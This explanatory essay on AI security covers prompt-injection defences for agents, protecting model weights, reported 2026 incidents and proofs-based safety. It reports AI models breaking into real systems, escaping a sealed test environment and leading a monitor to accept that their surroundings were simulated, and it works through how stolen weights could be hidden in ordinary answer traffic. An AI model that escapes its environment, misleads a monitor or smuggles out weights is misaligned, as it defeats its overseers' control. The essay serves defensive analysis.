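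*SPA* (2026) deals with agents that remember things between requests. If an agent saves a note from a website on Monday and the user asks it on Friday to follow up on the saved notes, the agent could mistake an attacker's sentence in the note for the user's own. SPA keeps the original labels on saved material and requires a complete plan before the agent uses any tool. In its tests, strict enforcement made agents less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more permissive approach, which lets an agent work freely with untrusted data and blocks only dangerous uses of it.

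Companies can add some defences to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Progent, first published in 2025, checks every use of a tool against rules, such as a list of accounts the agent may pay. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system called a language model about 15 times as often. The completion rate for office tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, though it did not fall for banking tasks.

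Progent's gate is an ordinary program, but a language model writes its rules, so Narisetty and colleagues also designed an attack to mislead that model. The attack succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. They warn that it may have been weak, because disguising its instruction as harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it.

Most evidence for these designs still comes from tests against fixed lists of attacks, and such tests made many earlier defences look far stronger than they were. A gate with fixed rules should be harder to beat than a filter for hostile text, because rewording an attack doesn't change which accounts are approved. An attacker can still look for harmful actions that the rules permit, such as paying an approved supplier twice.

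### Keeping the weights from leaving

An AI company also has to protect the model itself. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues of the research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Security level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
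| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels describe which attackers should fail, so a company that verifies its software still cannot reach level 5 if a spy can bribe an engineer or tamper with a chip.

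AI companies don't publish their security level, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Indirect signs suggest that they are below level 5. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 aimed to protect the weights of its stronger models from most attackers, but not from states that specifically target the company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach level 5, the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for that level, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare.

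The size of the weights gives defenders an unusual advantage. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, even an attacker with full control of those computers needs a long time to send out a full copy:

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same model compressed to half the size |
|---|---|---|
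| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 kB per second | 32 years | 16 years |

For example, copying a terabyte (10¹² bytes) at 1,000 bytes per second takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The company would probably have replaced the model long before the thief finished. A theft that took twelve days would be much riskier for the company, but would still give it time to notice.

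A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic the company needs. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second for each user, at about four bytes per token. Each user then needs 200 bytes per second, so a limit of 1 kB per second would allow only five users at a time. A service with a million simultaneous users would send out 200 MB per second. If an attacker could disguise stolen data as ordinary answers in 1% of this traffic, they could extract a terabyte in about six days. Tight limits therefore suit computers used for storage and research better than those that serve the public. For public services, a company could rerun a sample of requests on separate machines and check that the answers match.

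A program that enforces such a limit can be very small, because it only has to count the bytes it has sent and wait before sending more than the limit allows. Programmers could prove it correct in much the same way as the sixteen-byte routine, using the invariant that the total sent never exceeds the allowance so far. The proof would hold whatever software the attacker controlled on the other side, provided all outgoing data passed through the counter, so it would not cover data carried out of the building on a disk.

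The limit also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that, unlike weights, these ideas are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. At 1 kB per second, an attacker could send out a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method in ten seconds.

### What gave way in 2026

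In four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. The Record traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test machines. Irregular specialises in AI security, so expertise alone does not prevent such mistakes.

A verified kernel would have correctly applied the wrong network setting, so it would not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic later concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The specification was unusually simple, because the instructions given to the models already stated that the models had no internet access. Before each test, somebody could have checked the network against that statement or tried to open a website from inside the test environment.

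Software can also check such settings in advance. Amazon offers its cloud customers a tool that uses automated reasoning to find any path their network settings leave open to the internet. The tool verifies the configuration instead of the code. People must still state which paths should exist and run the check on the network they actually use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every test. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. On its own computing clusters, the company blocks all outbound traffic by default and has reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights.

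Anthropic also uses AI models to monitor other models, but these monitors can be misled too. When the company ran one new kind of monitor on the records of the incidents, the monitor missed the case that most concerned the company. The model under test had argued in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A rule that blocks every outgoing connection would have worked whatever the model argued. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour, so they are useful as an additional layer.

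In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Of the year's incidents, this is the one verified code would most clearly have helped to prevent. A proof that programs inside the environment could communicate only through approved channels would have ruled out the escape, if the proof had covered the faulty component and rested on true assumptions.

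In October, AI agents from the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in third-party software. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, Anthropic's stronger software only diverted the attackers to its suppliers' software. Verification by the suppliers could have helped, but nobody has named the products or their flaws, so it is impossible to tell whether a proof would have covered the flaws.

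The intrusion also provides some evidence that isolation works. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no weights, source code or customer conversations. According to Cathedral, however, they reached internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. RAND says valuable ideas are stored in such messages, among other places, so protecting the weights is not enough to protect what the company knows.

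Two security lapses had already affected Anthropic's Mythos model that spring. Before the model was announced, a publicly accessible database revealed its existence, as Fortune (2026) reports. Outsiders later gained access to the restricted model, partly using information from a breach at a supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. Correct code would not have prevented the first lapse, because the database's permissions let the public read it. It might not have prevented the second either, since a correct program still lets people in if its access rules are too weak.

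These incidents don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. Companies can disclose only the intrusions they know about, and the organisations that Claude attacked had not noticed the attacks, according to The Record. A state that used a zero-day to copy a model's weights would have good reason to hide it. Failures involving settings and suppliers may therefore be overrepresented among the known cases.

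### The parts without a proof

Verified software covers only a small part of what an AI company runs. Most servers have x86 processors with many cores, but seL4's proofs cover only one core and include no security theorems for x86. Large models need thousands of accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. The drivers that control them are large and change often, and nobody has proved a complete one correct. Manufacturers keep parts of the chips' design and built-in software secret, so outsiders can't prove much about them.

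Accelerators are a particular problem because they access memory directly, so a faulty driver could break seL4's assumption that such devices behave properly. Many computers have a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach. If that unit and the code that configures it are correct, the kernel can be safe even when the driver is faulty.

Suppliers' software is harder to cover because a company can't prove anything about code it can't see. It can demand proofs from its suppliers, but few business products have even a written specification. Meanwhile, it can apply least privilege to suppliers as well as to agents. A program for managing job applications needs no connection to the computers that hold the weights, and without one, its flaws can't expose the weights directly.

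Engineers can also place the most important check outside the complicated hardware and software. If a separate, simple device limits all outgoing data from a cluster, flaws in the accelerators, drivers and operating systems inside don't let the weights leave any faster over the network. DARPA's helicopter similarly kept unverified camera software apart from the flight controls. But the device protects only against copying. An attacker inside the cluster could still corrupt a training run or change a model's answers without sending out any more data.

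## Would proofs hold against a far more capable attacker?

The attackers so far have been people or the AI models of 2026. Reading (d), that a capable enough attacker always finds a vulnerability, also covers attackers far more intelligent than the people who built the system. In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz, known for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated the dangers of AI that intelligent with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that it could kill everyone. Hotz brought up formally proven software as a defence, although he had found it very laborious when he tried it. If a theorem rules out an attack and its assumptions are true, the attack fails however clever the attacker is. Yudkowsky's writings give reason to doubt that the assumptions would be true, because people may not get them right against an opponent much smarter than they are.

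### A limit that intelligence does not change

The one-time pad, an old encryption method, shows how strong a theorem of this kind can be. The sender flips each bit of the message wherever a random key has a 1, and never uses that key again. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the eight bits 11111011. The message was the letter H if the key was 10110011, or the letter p if the key was 10001011. Every possible letter fits exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only the message's length. Better mathematics or a faster computer would not help, because the intercepted bits contain no further information about the message.

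Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. People seldom use the method, because the key must be as long as the message and delivered secretly. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key or photographs the screen.

### How attack and defence scale

Defenders might win even without proofs if flaws are finite, as Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued about Firefox. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled the contest between attackers and defenders in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) and found that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

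Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
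|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The attacker often finds nothing when both sides search badly, and when both search very well, the defender has usually fixed whatever the attacker finds. Extra ability also stops helping the attacker after a certain point. If the defender finds 99% of flaws, an attacker who finds every flaw succeeds only about 18% of the time.

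The calculation assumes that the defender's methods could find any of the flaws. If they cannot detect one particular flaw among the 20, however long the defender searches, an attacker who finds 99% of flaws succeeds about 99% of the time. A proof eliminates all flaws of the kind it covers, so the attacker's chance of using one is zero in every row.

Defenders can also look for vulnerabilities before attackers do. A developer can scan code before releasing it, and an AI company can give defenders a new model before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some of Yudkowsky's critics therefore expect each new model to face software that a slightly weaker one has already checked. That will happen only if AI improves gradually and owners install the fixes. The number of targets also matters. An attacker with a 2% chance of breaking into each company can expect to break into about 20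 if it tries 1,000, and will do better by starting with those that haven't updated their software.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers AI's skill at finding flaws a serious but temporary danger. In *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), he rejects the view that a defender must always spend more on AI than the attacker does. Proofs support his position, because an attacker who spends ten times as much looking for the flaws a proof excludes still finds none.

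Buterin expects a small "secure core", such as the kernel of an operating system, to manage everything important, while careless AI-written code runs outside it with as few permissions as possible. DARPA's helicopter already had this structure. Buterin expects people to disprove the saying that bugs are inevitable, but only for the secure core.

### Gaps that nobody listed

Yudkowsky's 2017 essays contrast "security mindset" with ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer imagines a thief stealing the file of users' passwords, and encrypts it. A programmer with security mindset stores only the output of putting each password through a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, so the passwords' safety no longer depends on keeping the file or an encryption key secret. The aim is a short argument that the system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible.

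People who verify software have the same aim when they try to keep the trusted base small. Yudkowsky and the optimists therefore disagree less about proofs than about whether anyone can list all the assumptions. He gives the example of someone in the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. That person might suggest running a stream through the living room, but could not suggest an air conditioner, which relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. A much smarter AI might likewise exploit something that no engineer has included in a model of a computer.

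Spectre and Rowhammer were surprises of this sort. A stranger one came in 2015, when Mordechai Guri and colleagues made a computer with no network connection send data to a nearby mobile phone. Their program moved data to and from memory in a regular pattern, which made the wiring emit weak radio waves. A correct proof that the program never used a network card would not have prevented the leak.

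But all these attacks used well-known physics that engineers had left out of their models. Physicists understand what happens in a chip at room temperature far better than anyone in the tenth century understood heat, so an attack based on entirely unknown laws seems unlikely. A great many known effects could still combine in ways nobody has worked out, and a smarter attacker would be better at finding those combinations.

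Some physical defences work even if nobody predicted the attack. A well-built metal enclosure around the computer would have blocked Guri's signal, and would block other radio signals however a program produced them. Adam Chlipala argues that a proof likewise needs no list of attacks. But the computer inside the enclosure still needs power and cooling, and an attacker could try to send signals through either.

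One gap is also not always enough for an attacker. Attackers have normally needed two flaws to escape Firefox's sandbox, and a designer can add further layers. Layers that only delay an attacker lose much of their value against an AI that thinks much faster than people, because it might do a human intruder's week of work in a few minutes. A limit on outgoing data doesn't have this weakness, because it slows all attackers equally, however fast they think.

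### Proofs that rest on hard problems

Most proofs about encryption rely on the assumption that the attacker can't solve a certain mathematical problem, and whether that holds depends directly on the attacker's intelligence. Such a proof establishes only that anyone who could read a message could also solve the problem, which experts believe is too hard. Buterin describes a proof of this kind about the key exchange in Signal. An attacker who found a fast way to solve the underlying problem could read the messages without contradicting the theorem.

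He also recalls a case in which such a proof gave attackers a method. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed a form of encryption in which the owner publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and the sender transmits the remainder of the squared message after division by *n*. Rabin proved that decrypting messages is as hard as finding the two primes. Ronald Rivest soon noticed what this meant if an attacker could get the owner to decrypt chosen numbers. Take *n* = 77:

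1. The attacker picks 10 and squares it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves 23.
2. The attacker gets the owner to decrypt 23. Four numbers give 23 when squared in this way: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner cannot tell which one the attacker picked, and returns 45.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

If the owner had returned 10 or 67, the attacker would have had to try another number. The same steps work for numbers hundreds of digits long. Rabin's theorem was correct, but his threat model did not include an attacker who could ask for decryptions.

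### Two conjectures that fell in October 2026

Nobody has proved that no method can quickly solve the problems behind public-key encryption. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers believe the problems are hard mainly because many able people have tried and failed to solve them quickly. Two well-known conjectures about the speed of algorithms had the same kind of support until October 2026.

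One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The other concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps respectively, and researchers had conjectured that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

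The algorithm's central ideas were about 45 years old. It adapts a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 identity by Arnold Schönhage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Experts had failed for decades, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a solution could be built from tools they already had.

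Many problems got faster methods at once because researchers had spent years proving connections between them. They had shown that a faster method for one problem would give faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had taken this as evidence that the first problem was hard. When Claude found a faster method for a version of that problem, the same connections gave faster methods for all the others. Cryptography concentrates risk in a similar way, because the security of many products depends on a few problems being hard.

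The gain was tiny. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is about 1% less than *n*², and the more complicated method probably loses far more than that to overhead. Even ignoring overhead, the number of steps halves only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A related conjecture, about checking whether logical formulas have solutions, survived. Encryption doesn't depend on either conjecture, and a similar gain would hardly affect it. An attacker who had to try 2¹²⁸ keys would still have to try about 2^127.95. A discovery that halved the exponent would leave 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker.

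### Older keys and their replacements

The RSA method, which many websites and companies still use, depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is the public key. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software and factored RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 bits. This took ten days on many processors, equivalent to about 30 years on a single graphics processor (GPU), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was the second factoring record in 16 days.

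The standard formula for the best known factoring method gives a rough idea of what longer keys would cost:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

A company with 11,000 GPUs could break a 1,024-bit key in a month. No foreseeable number of ordinary computers could break the 2,048-bit keys in common use unless somebody finds a much better method.

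AI has found somewhat better attacks on RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and found a way to factor such keys with less computation. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5. A saving of that size in factoring would matter little for longer keys, because by the same formula, about 75 extra bits on a 2,048-bit key would cancel it.

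Forging an RSA signature may not require factoring. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys, which standards bodies had already told people to stop using. In some uses, 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys are also less secure than experts had estimated.

A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length, so companies are moving to methods based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal version of Claude, on these methods. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, calls the attack "galactic", meaning far too large ever to run. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers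 say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest version of the new standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

The discovery matters because, as CIRG explains, the security of these methods against quantum computers would increase much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will threaten the keys people use. Three companion papers support the security of lattice methods. Lean has checked the proofs, but only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers, as Martin notes, so a mistake in a statement could have gone unnoticed.

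CIRG recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that owners can replace a broken method quickly. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare already uses a lattice method, typically combined with an older one so that an attacker has to break both.

Replacing a broken encryption method protects only future messages. A spy who records encrypted traffic in 2026 can decrypt it in 2036 if somebody has broken the method by then. A mathematical breakthrough is therefore worse than most software flaws for anyone who needs to keep secrets for years.

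### If all public-key encryption failed

Combining methods works less well if they all fail together. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that AI might show that strangers can never agree on a secret over a public channel. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described this possibility in 1995 and called it Minicrypt. Public-key methods need problems with mathematical structure, and that structure may also help an attacker. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards. According to preliminary estimates, an attack found with AI assistance in August 2026 brought McEliece, a method that had survived for almost 50 years, below the official security threshold.

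Methods in which both sides already share a key are safer, because designers can build them from almost any function that scrambles its input thoroughly. If someone finds a faster attack, designers can add more scrambling or lengthen the key. Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a version of the AES cipher with 7 rounds of scrambling, but the full cipher has at least 10 rounds and remains comfortably secure against it.

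Losing public-key encryption would severely harm private messaging, since people would have to exchange keys in person or trust an intermediary. It would do less damage inside a data centre, because an AI company can deliver shared keys to its own computers by hand and sign software using only hash functions. Protecting a model's weights therefore need not depend on the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which are the most fragile.

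AI may also make the surviving assumptions more trustworthy. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks now is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because organisations are choosing replacements for RSA. A method that withstands a serious attack by such models deserves more confidence than one that only a few hundred specialists have studied, though that confidence should fall if a much stronger model appears a year later.

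### Proofs about what an AI does

Secure code and encryption can keep an AI inside a computer or keep thieves out. Some researchers want proofs to cover the AI's actions in the world as well. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that such proofs are the only path to advanced AI that people can reliably control. Even a superhuman AI cannot prove a false theorem, so they want machines that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. They hope other AI systems will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify.

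In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), published under his online name, Hotz says the central disagreement is whether AIs will resemble formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices". He predicts that they will remain something like the latter forever. If he is right, the proofs have to cover a gate around the network, because nobody will be able to state and prove much about the network itself.

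*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general design that allows for this. It has three parts, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an AI controls how much water flows into a tank:

- **World model**, a mathematical description of the surroundings: at least 2 litres drain from the tank every minute.
- **Specification**, a statement of what must not happen: the tank must never hold more than 100 litres at the end of a minute.
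- **Verifier**, which checks each action against the other two: it allows an inflow only if the current level plus the inflow, minus 2, is at most 100.

In the model, if the tank starts with no more than 100 litres, it stays within the limit whatever the AI proposes. The argument is the same as for the loop in the sixteen-byte routine. But the guarantee fails if somebody blocks the drain. At 90 litres, the verifier allows an inflow of 12, and the tank then holds 102.

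Realistic world models would have to include uncertainty, so Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple designed the British government's Safeguarded AI programme around the same idea. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million and set out to develop a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's proposals for tasks such as running an electricity grid.

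### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that these plans promise too much. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the world only as far as the model matches the world. For the most serious dangers, he doubts that anyone can build a good enough model or measure the present state of the world precisely enough to use it. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before the dangers arrive. He warns that people would have to keep inspecting physical machines to make sure a proof still applied to them.

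Programmers could prove that a machine for making DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of known viruses. Proving that it never makes anything dangerous would require predicting what any sequence would do in a human body, which biologists cannot do.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model needn't be exact. The model of the tank gives only a lower limit on how fast the water drains, and engineers can choose a cautious one. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to approve everything that is safe. The DNA machine could make only sequences that people have already studied. This would make it less useful for research, but the rule would be easy to state and prove.

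The doubt that AI would help now looks half right. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs on a scale that few people expected in 2024, so the work of writing proofs is a much smaller obstacle. But they have not produced a reliable model of the human body or of a national economy, and a proof checker cannot check whether such a model is accurate.

The quality of the model limits the guarantee. If a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, the proof cannot justify an overall figure much below 1%. The danger is greater if the AI behind the gate is hostile. Accidents only occasionally involve situations that the model gets wrong, but a hostile AI would look for actions that are safe in the model and harmful in reality, much as an attacker looks for an image that a neural network misclassifies. A model that is accurate in 99.9% of situations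 could therefore be poor protection against a hostile AI.

Designers can reduce this risk by giving the AI fewer choices. An AI that can only open or close one valve has little room to search for errors in the model, and an overflow pipe would protect the tank even if the drain were blocked. An AI that writes software with proofs is also a comparatively good case, because engineers understand processors far better than bodies or economies. Conversation is much harder, because proving that an AI's advice never manipulates anyone would require a model of how people respond to arguments and a definition of manipulation, and researchers have neither.
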